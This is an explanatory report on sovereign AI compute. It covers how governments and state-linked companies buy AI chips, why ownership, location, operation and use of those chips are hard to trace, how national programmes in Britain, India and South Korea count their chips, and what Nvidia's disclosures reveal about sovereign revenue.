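# Sovereign AI compute: state-linked purchases of AI chips and the problem of tracking where chips go

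## What sovereign AI compute is and what it means to track a chip

Sovereign AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that a government pays for, supports or arranges because it considers it a national interest. It consists mainly of specialised chips in data centres, and the American company Nvidia designs a large share of them. Governments and government-backed companies now buy these chips in great numbers. Outsiders who want to know where the chips went and who controls them have to piece the answer together from company accounts, customs records, contracts and licences that were written for other purposes.

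### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes open data on AI hardware, an Nvidia H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and frontier AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but over 66% of the computing capacity. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to late October 2026.

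The gap between Nvidia's share of units and its share of capacity is the reason a plain count of chips misleads. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing capacity available for AI, and analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ an H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so Epoch AI counts one million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure for chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic.

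The H100e is a convenient but fairly crude unit. It is based on peak arithmetic speed and ignores memory and the links between chips, which both matter a good deal for running a finished model, so two countries with the same H100e total may not be able to do the same amount of work. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the group's datasets and findings, estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 over a year in which ordinary compute grew by a factor of 2.6.

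### What "sovereign" covers

In late 2023 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, began promoting the idea that every country should have its own AI system, trained on domestic data and built on local infrastructure. He called this "sovereign AI", according to The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*. Lee's early 2024 post on Nvidia's blog, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, defines the term as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks.

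That definition covers much more than chips, but the term is narrower as a sales category. Epoch AI describes it as Nvidia's name for compute investments that non-US governments support or facilitate to further their national interests, and puts these at around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

Sovereign AI compute doesn't have to be state-owned, and Epoch AI's impression is that companies own most of the chips. Lee's examples include Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group iliad that was building a supercomputer with 1,016 H100s, and Singapore's national supercomputing centre, a public body.

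The sovereign AI label does not show where the chips are, either. Swisscom, which is majority-owned by the Swiss government, announced that its Italian subsidiary Fastweb would build an Nvidia supercomputer to train an Italian-language model. Lee lists the project under sovereign AI without saying which country's sovereignty it serves. Conversely, US hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) often build data centres abroad, and the chips in them may have no connection to the host country's government.

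"State-linked buyer" is a more useful term for following public money. It means any buyer of AI chips that is a government body or a company that a government owns, funds, guarantees or directs, including when someone else buys the chips on its behalf. Swisscom qualifies because the Swiss government is its majority shareholder. Scaleway would qualify only if a government funded, guaranteed or directed its purchase. A US national laboratory with a large GPU cluster also qualifies, although Nvidia's category excludes the US government.

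Nvidia's 2026 post *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* reuses much of Lee's text but drops the word "sovereign", though the company's financial filings still mention "sovereign customers".

### Why governments want compute at home

The motives for pursuing sovereign AI listed by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, include protecting national security and domestic industry, controlling sensitive data, and avoiding reliance on foreign technology. Language is another motive. Singapore, for instance, has built two families of open models, SEA-LION and MERaLiON, to represent Southeast Asian languages better than foreign models do.

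The data-law argument for sovereign compute, as Nvidia put it in a 2026 post, is that models running on local infrastructure should be subject only to local law. Location alone cannot guarantee this, because the United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A data centre in Paris run by an American company may therefore fall under both French and American law.

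Governments also fear being cut off. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes a growing worry among them that depending on foreign providers for critical AI infrastructure undermines the national interest. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to another Nvidia chip in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. Such quick changes in the terms of access give even governments that are not current targets some grounds for worry.

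A domestic data centre full of Nvidia chips only partly addresses this fear, because the next generation of chips has to come from the same supplier. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI sell under this heading, concludes that the products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependencies. CSET calls the usual outcome "partial sovereignty". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) likewise treats sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. A country can therefore have some kinds of control over a chip and lack others. The simplest way to identify them is to follow a chip from the factory to its user.

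### The path of one chip

Nvidia designs the GPUs bound for some government-backed data centres but does not make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. Components may therefore cross a border before there is a finished chip to track.

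*How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the packaged chip then goes into an accelerator device, the device into a server, and the server into a data-centre rack. Server assemblers do much of this work. Chipmakers recognise revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, and for Nvidia that customer is often an assembler, which may have no intention of using the chip.

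Nvidia sorts its revenue by the location of the immediate customer's headquarters. *Segment Information*, a note in its accounts for the year to January 2026, shows $42.3 billion of revenue under Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. It lists public-sector bodies among its indirect customers, who buy through somebody else, and not among its direct customers.

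Server assembly can add another country to a chip's route. Mexico exported $46.9 billion of enterprise servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, and Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) links the trade to investment by Taiwanese manufacturers. A chip on this route leaves Taiwan as a component and leaves Mexico inside a server, so the two countries' customs records list it as different goods.

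The assembler may ship the server straight to its buyer, or to a distributor or system integrator that sells it on. Any border crossing along the way may need a US export licence, depending on the chip, the destination and, under several rules, where the buyer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters. Licensing can also lengthen the route. Licences for Nvidia's H200 chip require an inspection in the United States before the chips go on to customers in China, according to Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026.

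Chips can take weeks or months to start running after they reach the data centre. Ownership often becomes more complicated at this stage. A technology company may hold the hardware jointly with a developer or outside investors through a special-purpose vehicle, and even a sole owner may have pledged the cluster as collateral for its debt.

The owner may run the machines itself or have a cloud operator run them and sell time on them. Some chips are rented out twice. For example, Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds, the smaller and newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and then rents it to its own customers.

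The tenant is at the end of the path and is the organisation that uses chips somebody else owns or runs. OpenAI and Anthropic are tenants for the vast majority of their compute. Rent is separate from the purchase price of the chips and shows up in the cloud company's revenue. No goods move when a tenant signs a lease, so customs officers have nothing to record.

The tenant can be the chipmaker itself. By late July 2026, Nvidia had committed $36 billion to renting capacity, typically for six years, from AI cloud companies that buy its hardware. The cloud companies may withdraw the capacity and sell it to other customers, including sovereign ones, whenever they find a better price, so the user of a given chip can change from one month to the next.

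### Five questions about the same chips

This path raises five questions about any batch of chips: who paid for it, who owns it, where it is, who operates it, and who uses it. A paper by researchers at the universities of Oxford and Aalto, which a Chinese research site lists as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), uses three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data-centre owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. Both lists cover territory and ownership. The vendor's nationality matters for a country's dependence on future supplies, but it does not help locate a chip that has already left the factory. Payment, operation and use need separate questions because different parties often handle them in state-linked deals.

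A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty of tracking chips. A state investment fund pays for 10,000 H100s, which would cost $340 million at the 2022 release price, excluding servers, buildings and power. A local company owns the chips and installs them in a data centre near the capital. An American cloud company operates them under contract, and a foreign AI laboratory rents all the capacity.

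| Question | Record | Party in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The fund's annual report | The state fund |
| Who owns the chips? | The owner's balance sheet | The local company |
| Where do they stand? | The import declaration | The distributor that brought them into the country |
| Who operates them? | The operating contract | The American cloud company |
| Who uses them? | The rental agreement | The foreign laboratory |

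All five records are accurate, but each gives a different name. Nvidia's accounts might list the same sale under Taiwan if the assembler has its headquarters there. An analyst who read the fund's report and the laboratory's rental agreement as two separate projects would count 20,000 H100e instead of 10,000. Even without that mistake, the analyst would have to choose which country to assign the chips to. They belong to the fund's country by location and ownership, to the United States by operation, and to the laboratory's home country by use. If the laboratory's lease ended and a domestic university took its place, the country of use would change even though the chips had not moved.

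### Who needs the answers

Export-control officials, especially those at the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), need to know whether a chip is in the place and with the user that the exporter declared. Moving a chip to another place or user is called diversion. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, a wide range that reflects how thin the evidence is.

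Researchers estimating how much AI capacity each country has can easily confuse the compute a country controls with the compute located there. CSET writes that the United States controls 75% of global AI compute and China 15%. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two American figures are similar but don't confirm each other, because CSET's is for control, Epoch AI's is for location, and American companies control many chips abroad.

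Epoch AI tracks chip ownership and chip use in separate datasets. Its ownership data counts rented chips as the cloud company's, while the dataset described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute that leading AI developers use. The ownership data does not measure state control. Its "China" category, for example, covers companies based in mainland China and does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips.

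To plan supply, a ministry that has helped pay for 10,000 chips needs to know how many its own universities, hospitals and companies can book, and whether a foreign operator could suspend the service. The answers depend on the operating contract and the rental agreements, which the ministry may never have signed, rather than on who owns the chips.

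## What national programmes buy, and who ends up owning the chips

A ministry that has helped pay for 10,000 AI chips may own all, some or none of them, depending on how it spent the money. Some governments buy a machine for a public laboratory. Others pay private cloud companies to install chips and rent them out cheaply, or take a stake in a new company that will own a data centre. A government can also broker a deal in which national firms promise to buy chips with their own money. Official announcements tend to use the same few words for all these arrangements ("secured", "onboarded", "investment"), so published chip counts are hard to compare.

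### Machines for public research

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is among the simplest of these arrangements. The British government paid for it, the university runs it, and researchers and companies apply for free time on it. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a machine at Cambridge, formed the first phase of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's national pool of AI supercomputers. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for research proposals, gives Isambard-AI's size as 5,444 H100s.

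Even here the public documents are vague about the legal owner. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* says that the science department "funded" the resource and the university's supercomputing centre "delivered" the machine. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the universities "host" the systems, that the money comes through the public research funder UKRI, and that users sign access agreements with hosts and funders. Under these descriptions, either the state or the university could hold title. This probably matters little while the funder has a say in who gets access, but anyone sorting the world's chips into "government-owned" and "other" would have to guess where these belong.

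The cost is also unclear. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, gives £250 million for the initial stage, while the 2025 call for proposals gives £300 million. The UK government's archived page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts the expected cost at about £350 million by 2030. That last figure covers a longer period, but the gap between the other two has no obvious explanation.

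Cambridge's newer machine, Zenith, runs on AMD's MI355X chips in Dell hardware, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). Estimates of state buying based on Nvidia's sales would miss purchases like this. The University of Cambridge designed the machine and operates it with government funding. BeBeez (2026) reported that nobody disclosed its precise specifications at the June 2026 launch, so the number of chips it contains is not public. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith as the machines open to users, and no longer lists Dawn.

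JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is much larger, with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and a budget of roughly €500 million that includes operation. It opened in September 2025. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with member states, holds title to the machine, and the German centre operates it. France's Jean Zay is smaller but has a similar arrangement. GENCI, a company owned by the French state and public research bodies, finances the equipment, and the national research centre CNRS runs it. An extension in 2024 added 1,456 H100s.

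Governments do not always buy the supercomputers they plan. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Britain's cancelled £900 million exascale supercomputer as an example of political uncertainty disrupting long-term plans. In a later roadmap, the government pledged a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and more than £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. Salmon notes that the Labour government and its predecessor argued at length over whether the Edinburgh machine had any funding.

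### Public money, private clouds

The IndiaAI Mission pays mainly for the use of chips. Private cloud companies approved by the mission offer GPUs in their own data centres, and start-ups and academics book time on them through a government portal at a subsidised rate. PIB, the Indian government's press office, gave the rate in February 2026 as ₹65 an hour, less than one US dollar. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports 14 providers with data centres in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and other cities. These providers, rather than the government, appear to own the chips.

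India's official count is of GPUs "onboarded", which does not show how many are switched on. In June 2025 the mission had approved 34,333 GPUs, but providers had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. On 17 February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised to add 20,000 within a week to the 38,000 already onboarded, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). Five weeks later his junior minister gave parliament a figure of 38,231, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). A Digital India page marked as updated on 5 November 2026 still gives the figure as "more than 38 thousand", but it may be out of date, because the ministry has reportedly added another 24,000, for a total of 62,000.

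Japan's industry ministry helps companies buy equipment, which the companies then own. In April 2024 it offered five companies up to ¥72.5 billion, with by far the largest share going to the cloud company Sakura Internet. Canada's C$2 billion sovereign compute strategy, published in December 2024, includes up to C$700 million to attract private data-centre investment, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time.

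South Korea also puts public money into hardware that cloud companies install and run. After a tender that closed in April 2026, the science ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to provide 9,704 GPUs under a budget of 2.08 trillion won. According to Digital Today, these will be 2,016 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 7,688 B300s. Of the total, 6,376 will go to Korean AI models, national projects and researchers, and the companies will use the other 3,328, about a third, for their own cloud services. Digital Today names the company that will install each batch but not the chips' owner, so the clearest evidence of state control is the share set aside for public purposes.

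### Companies that states and firms own together

South Korea's National AI Computing Centre is a public-private consortium, according to *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* (한, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report on its groundbreaking in August 2026. The science ministry, a state-backed growth fund and a consortium led by Samsung SDS set up a special-purpose company, KOACC, in June to build and run the centre. Public and private shareholders put in capital, and Samsung SDS is the largest shareholder. The centre will cost about 2.5 trillion won and should hold 15,000 AI chips when completed in 2028.

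In an arrangement like this, the public side owns shares in the company, which presumably owns the chips. The state's influence then depends on the size of its stake and on the shareholders' agreement. The Samsung SDS consortium was the only bidder, which probably left the government with less leverage in negotiating both.

The European Union plans something similar at a much larger scale. In April 2025, the European Commission set out a plan for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to attract private investors. Consortia of companies and public bodies would build and run them. Until a consortium signs its contracts, the chips for its site are only planned and have no owner.

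### South Korea's 260,000 chips

The government can also leave most of the buying to national companies and put its name to the deal. South Korea's 2025 agreement with Nvidia largely worked this way, while the Gulf deals involving Humain, G42 and Stargate UAE combine a brokered sale with state-linked owners. The Korean agreement also has an unusually good public record of what later happened to the number of chips in the deal.

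On 31 October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that the South Korean government and the country's industrial groups would add "over 260,000" of its GPUs, including more than 50,000 for the government. Daum News' *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea's AI ambitions* described a deal worth up to $10 billion that would raise the national stock from about 65,000 chips to more than 300,000. That price looks low compared with South Korea's own entry in the OECD's policy database. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) puts the government's cost at about $1.1 billion for 13,000 GPUs, or some $85,000 each, presumably with servers and installation. At that rate 260,000 would cost around $22 billion.

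A year later Choi Hyung-doo, an opposition member of parliament, obtained figures from the science ministry and NIPA, the agency that manages the purchases. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026) reports them. Choi has an obvious interest in making the programme look bad, but the numbers come from the bodies that run it.

Company plans account for 210,000 chips, about 81% of the total: 60,000 for Naver and 50,000 each for SK Telecom, Hyundai and Samsung. The ministry told Choi that it had no agreement or firm commitment from any of these companies and that each had announced its own plan. SK Telecom intends to start service in stages from 2029, Hyundai has not yet settled the details of its plan, and Samsung will buy over several years. The ministry gave no yearly figures because it said they were undecided or trade secrets.

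The government's target date for its 50,000 chips is 2028. The National AI Computing Centre accounts for 15,000 of these, which will include Korean-designed chips as well as GPUs. Nvidia's announcement counted the centre towards 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, so the government could meet its target in full with fewer Nvidia chips than announced.

The other 35,000 are direct purchases. In October 2026 the ministry described about that many chips as "secured", meaning contracted or ordered, but the physical count was about 32,000. The ministry reached the larger number by converting next-generation chips that had not yet arrived into equivalents of Nvidia's B200, a different unit from the H100e. It counted the 9,704 chips in the 2026 purchase as about 19,000 B200s, which should add more than 9,000 to the physical count, but the national total is only about 3,000 higher. Older chips that count for less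 than one B200 might explain the difference.

Only 13,100 government chips were in service. Another 8,500 for a national supercomputer and about 2,600 from the 2026 purchase were being installed, and about 7,100 had not arrived.

The funding for the 13,100 GPUs also predates the deal with Nvidia. It came from a supplementary budget of 1.46 trillion won that the ministry presented in May 2025, more than five months before the deal was announced. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October* reported a plan for 10,000 GPUs, with service starting as early as October 2025. The first batch reached the country in December, and The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea... "Accelerating AI Infrastructure Expansion"* treated it as the start of the larger programme. Researchers and companies received their first allocations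 in February 2026, about four months later than planned, but the purchase delivered roughly 3,000 more GPUs than the plan had called for.

Budget execution for the 2026 purchase ran well ahead of chip deliveries. The ministry reported that it had executed 79.8% of the budget by the end of August. The cloud companies had received half of the contract value as an advance in July, and NIPA was holding the rest of the executed money. By 8 October the companies had received 2,608 of the 9,704 GPUs, or 26.9%, and Samsung SDS had received none. Estimating deliveries from the budget figure alone would overstate the number of these chips in the country by a factor of about three.

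Chips in service can also be underused. The government allocates roughly 10,000 of the chips from the 2025 purchase, and their average monthly utilisation was 26.8% in March and 51.5% in September. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* gives 51.8% for September across 10,104 chips and 215 projects. The headline probably overstates the problem, because an average of about half does not mean that half of the chips stood idle all month, and the ministry says even skilled users reach 50 to 60%. But the start was slow, taking about six months to get from contract to allocation and another five to reach 50% utilisation.

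The situation had improved somewhat by November. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote on the 13th that the government had secured about 21,000 of its 35,000 B200-equivalents and that the other 14,000 would arrive by early 2027 (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*). In October "secured" had covered everything under contract, but in November it apparently covered only what had arrived. Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) reported that the first Vera Rubin systems were in the country by 26 November.

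None of this suggests that the government's own 50,000 chips are in serious trouble. The steepest drop, from 260,000 to 50,000, involved no cancellation, because the other 210,000 were never state purchases. This is a reason to distrust any national total that mixes public orders with companies' plans, including totals for countries where no member of parliament has asked for a breakdown.

In the table, a dash marks a number that is missing from the public record described above.

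| Programme and chips | Public money | Owner | Announced | Ordered | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain (H100) | Part of a first phase of about £300m | Not stated; University of Bristol runs it | 5,444 | 5,444 | 5,444 | 5,444 |
| Zenith, Britain (AMD MI355X) | £36m | Not stated; University of Cambridge runs it | – | – | – | Launched June 2026, count undisclosed |
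| JUPITER, EU and Germany (GH200) | About €500m | EuroHPC | About 24,000 | About 24,000 | About 24,000 | About 24,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission (various GPUs) | Part of a mission of over ₹10,000 crore | Apparently the 14 private providers | About 58,000 (February 2026) | 38,231 onboarded (March 2026) | About 17,300 installed (June 2025) | – |
| South Korea, 2025 purchase (B200, H200) | 1.46tn won | Not stated; Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao provide them | 10,000 | 13,100 | 13,100 | 13,100 |
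| South Korea, 2026 purchase (B300, Vera Rubin) | 2.08tn won | Not stated; Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice provide them | 15,000 B200s | 9,704 | 2,608 (8 October) | None (October) |
| South Korea, National AI Computing Centre (GPUs and Korean chips) | A share of about 2.5tn won | Presumably KOACC | 15,000 | – | – | Completion due 2028 |
| South Korea, company plans (Nvidia GPUs) | – | The companies | 210,000 | – | – | – |

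### Firms, territory and control

Most rows of the table give the country where the chips are, but in several the owner is uncertain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, addresses a related problem across the whole AI supply chain. It divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and records a country's "position" in an element in two ways. A country has a headquarters-linked position if a firm based there supplies the element, possibly from factories abroad, and a territorial position if the activity takes place there, whoever owns it.

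A country's headquarters-linked and territorial positions can differ widely. Switzerland has nine positions through companies based there and one through activity on its soil, while Vietnam has one through its firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. Their caution follows from their definitions, not from a measurement of control, but it applies directly to the programmes here. A data centre in Mumbai gives India a territorial position and Samsung SDS gives South Korea a headquarters-linked one, but each government's actual say depends on access agreements and shareholdings that neither category records.

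A position is also a yes-or-no entry. Several firms that supply the same element count once, so a country with one small data centre and a country with fifty can have the same position in data-centre capacity. The method shows where a country is present in the chain, but it cannot replace a count of chips.

Liu and Turobov then compared these positions with 117 policy documents from most of 47 countries and territories, the EU and the OECD. About a third of all references to specific elements were to four of them: public subsidy and investment, standards bodies, rules on where data may sit, and national datasets. The documents never mentioned a third of the 137 elements. In their reading, governments notice the finished product and overlook the materials, packaging and networking that make it work. They also separate policies that "fund" something from policies that "aspire" to it. Making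 the same distinction would improve most national chip totals.

### What the money buys, and from whom

The case for these programmes is strongest for public research, where few users could pay commercial prices. Salmon reports on an official evaluation of the AIRR by the consultants London Economics, who found 414 projects from 43 British universities and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". About two-fifths of users said the machines had led to new products, services or other innovations. A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. The government commissioned both reports, and the answers about innovation come from people who had received free computing time. The evidence of heavy use by universities seems solid, but the return estimate deserves less weight because the machines opened so recently.

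Estimates of unmet demand need even more care. Another consultancy, Technopolis, put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. The two figures can hardly refer to the same quantity, because Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million H100-hours a year, and meeting 15% of even the lower figure would take about a hundred machines of its size.

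The Carnegie Endowment (2026) objects to subsidy on other grounds, arguing that governments should not spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry and that countries struggling to attract AI data centres should first clear permitting backlogs and grid-connection queues. This seems persuasive for commercial data centres, and it raises a fair question about the 3,328 Korean chips that cloud companies will use for their own services. It is much less persuasive for a university supercomputer that no investor would have built.

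The more common criticism is that sovereign programmes buy dependence on a foreign chipmaker. According to Digital India's own page, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, reporting on research into where cloud data centres are, notes that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centres on their own territory run by domestically owned operators. Most of the chips inside were Nvidia's.

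On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive. The next morning, South Korea's science ministry met the company to discuss whether the chips would still come. Nvidia confirmed the plan. The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) gave the commitment as "up to" 260,000 GPUs, whereas the original announcement had said "over" 260,000.

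The buyer also has limited influence on price. South Korea's draft budget for 2027 sets aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 next-generation GPUs, or 385 million won each, compared with about 214 million in 2026. Newer chips do more work, so the higher price is weak evidence of overcharging. The ministry's conversion puts the 2026 purchase at about 110 million won per B200-equivalent, close to the price per chip in 2025.

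Defenders of the programmes mostly accept the dependence and argue that no one can avoid it. The Tony Blair Institute calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. Brookings (2026) argues that sovereign AI has valid aims but requires governments to manage their interdependence. These are good arguments against seeking complete independence, but they don't show how much bargaining power a particular buyer has. South Korea has some because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory in AI chips, but it is harder to see what India or Britain could withhold.

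Another response is to buy from a second supplier, as with Zenith, but AMD is also American, so this does little to reduce exposure to US export policy. Domestic chips would reduce it more. Britain announced an AI Hardware Plan in June 2026 to support its own chip companies, and ServerNews' *Великобритания потратит $1 млрд на ИИ-суперкомпьютер с британскими чипами* (2026) reported a planned $1 billion supercomputer with British chips. *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도* (한, 2026) reports that South Korea is already putting Korean processors into government systems and will compare their performance and cost with those of GPUs. The trial covers AI assistants and agents for civil servants. The government is still buying from Nvidia to train large national models.

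## What chipmakers' accounts say about sales to state-linked buyers

National programmes report their chips at different stages and in different units, so adding up their figures does not give a usable total. Executives at Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips, have given analysts a total of over $30 billion in sovereign AI revenue for the year to January 2026. However, the company's published revenue tables have no sovereign line, and outsiders cannot reconstruct the total because Nvidia has not published the list of customers behind it.

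### The sovereign revenue series

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2025 roughly covers calendar year 2024. In May 2024, chief financial officer Colette Kress gave a first estimate of the company's sovereign AI revenue. She said it had been nothing the year before and could approach the high single-digit billions of dollars in fiscal 2025. She raised the forecast three months later.

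| Date of statement | Period | Sovereign AI revenue | Growth of all data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Fiscal 2025, forecast | Approaching high single-digit billions of dollars | – |
| August 2024 | Fiscal 2025, forecast | Low double-digit billions | – |
| August 2025 | Fiscal 2026, forecast | Over $20 billion, more than double the year before | – |
| February 2026 | Fiscal 2026, result | Over $30 billion, more than triple the year before | 68% |
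| May 2026 | Quarter to April 2026 | Up more than 80% on the year | 92% |
| August 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 | More than triple the year before, up 35% on the quarter | 117% |
| November 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 | More than triple the year before | 110% |

Public supercomputing centres outside the United States had bought Nvidia GPUs for more than a decade, and Switzerland's Piz Daint had run on them since 2013. The starting point of "nothing" therefore cannot be literally true if the category means chips that governments paid for. Nvidia more likely created a new category for AI projects and began counting from zero, so some of the early growth may be relabelled sales.

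The result for fiscal 2026 was about 50% higher than the forecast made six months earlier. Nvidia's quarterly remarks for fiscal 2027 include growth rates but no dollar amounts, so any total for that year is an estimate.

### What share of Nvidia's sales this is

NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion and total revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026. Sovereign revenue of $30 billion is 15.5% of data-centre revenue and 13.9% of total revenue.

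The sovereign share for fiscal 2025 has to be estimated from the growth rate. If sovereign revenue more than tripled to $30 billion in fiscal 2026, it was below $10 billion the year before. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre figures for fiscal 2025 add up to $115.2 billion, which puts the sovereign share under 8.7%. But in August 2024 Nvidia forecast "low double-digit billions", which implies at least $10 billion. The forecast and the growth rate can be reconciled only if the true figure was very close to $10 billion, if Nvidia narrowly missed its forecast, or if the fiscal 2026 total was somewhat above $30 billion.

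"Over $30 billion" is imprecise. If the fiscal 2026 figure were $34.9 billion, the sovereign share would be 18% of data-centre revenue, and sovereign revenue in fiscal 2025 could have been as high as $11.6 billion, or about 10%. The increase in the share is more certain than its level. Sovereign revenue at least tripled while data-centre revenue grew by 68%, so the share rose by a factor of at least 1.8, whatever the exact dollar amounts. Epoch AI's statement that sovereign customers made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 relies on the same remarks, so it is not independent confirmation.

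According to NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), sovereign revenue in the three months to April 2026 was more than 80% higher than a year earlier, while data-centre revenue was 92% higher. The sovereign share of data-centre revenue therefore fell slightly over the year, unless "more than 80%" meant 92% or more.

In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that the sovereign business had grown by 35% since the previous quarter and had more than tripled over the year. The tripling is due in large part to a weak quarter in 2025. If sovereign revenue in the three months to April 2025 is set at 100, taking the reported growth of "more than 80%" as 80% puts it at 180 a year later. A further 35% brings it to 243 in the three months to July 2026. That is more than triple the figure for the three months to July 2025, which must therefore have been below 81. Sovereign sales would then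 have fallen by about a fifth between the spring and summer of 2025, while data-centre revenue rose by 5%. If "more than 80%" meant nearly 90%, the fall would still be about 15%.

On the same arithmetic, the sovereign share was only 7 to 12% larger in the summer of 2026 than in the spring of 2025 (a share of 15%, for example, would have become 16 or 17%). This is a much smaller increase than "more than tripled" suggests. Another possible explanation is that Nvidia widened the category between its May and August calls, but no public information would distinguish that from a weak summer.

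AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November 2026 call, reports that sovereign revenue again more than tripled, while the data-centre business grew 110%. The sovereign share was almost certainly higher over the first nine months of fiscal 2027 than in the same months of fiscal 2026. It could have stayed level or fallen only if the spring quarter, the one with weak growth in fiscal 2027, had supplied more than three-quarters of sovereign revenue in those months of fiscal 2026. The full-year share looks likely to be somewhat above 15.5%, but the growth rates do not allow a useful estimate of how far above.

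### Who the sovereign customers are

When Kress gave the $30 billion figure in February 2026, she said the growth came mainly from customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. This is an odd list for a category called sovereign AI because it omits Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments had announced the largest projects, and South Korea, Japan and India, which have some of the best-documented public programmes.

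Timing explains part of this. The US government authorised the first big shipments to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain only in November 2025, about two months before Nvidia's fiscal year ended. South Korea's first batch of government GPUs arrived in December. Most of the revenue from both would fall in fiscal 2027.

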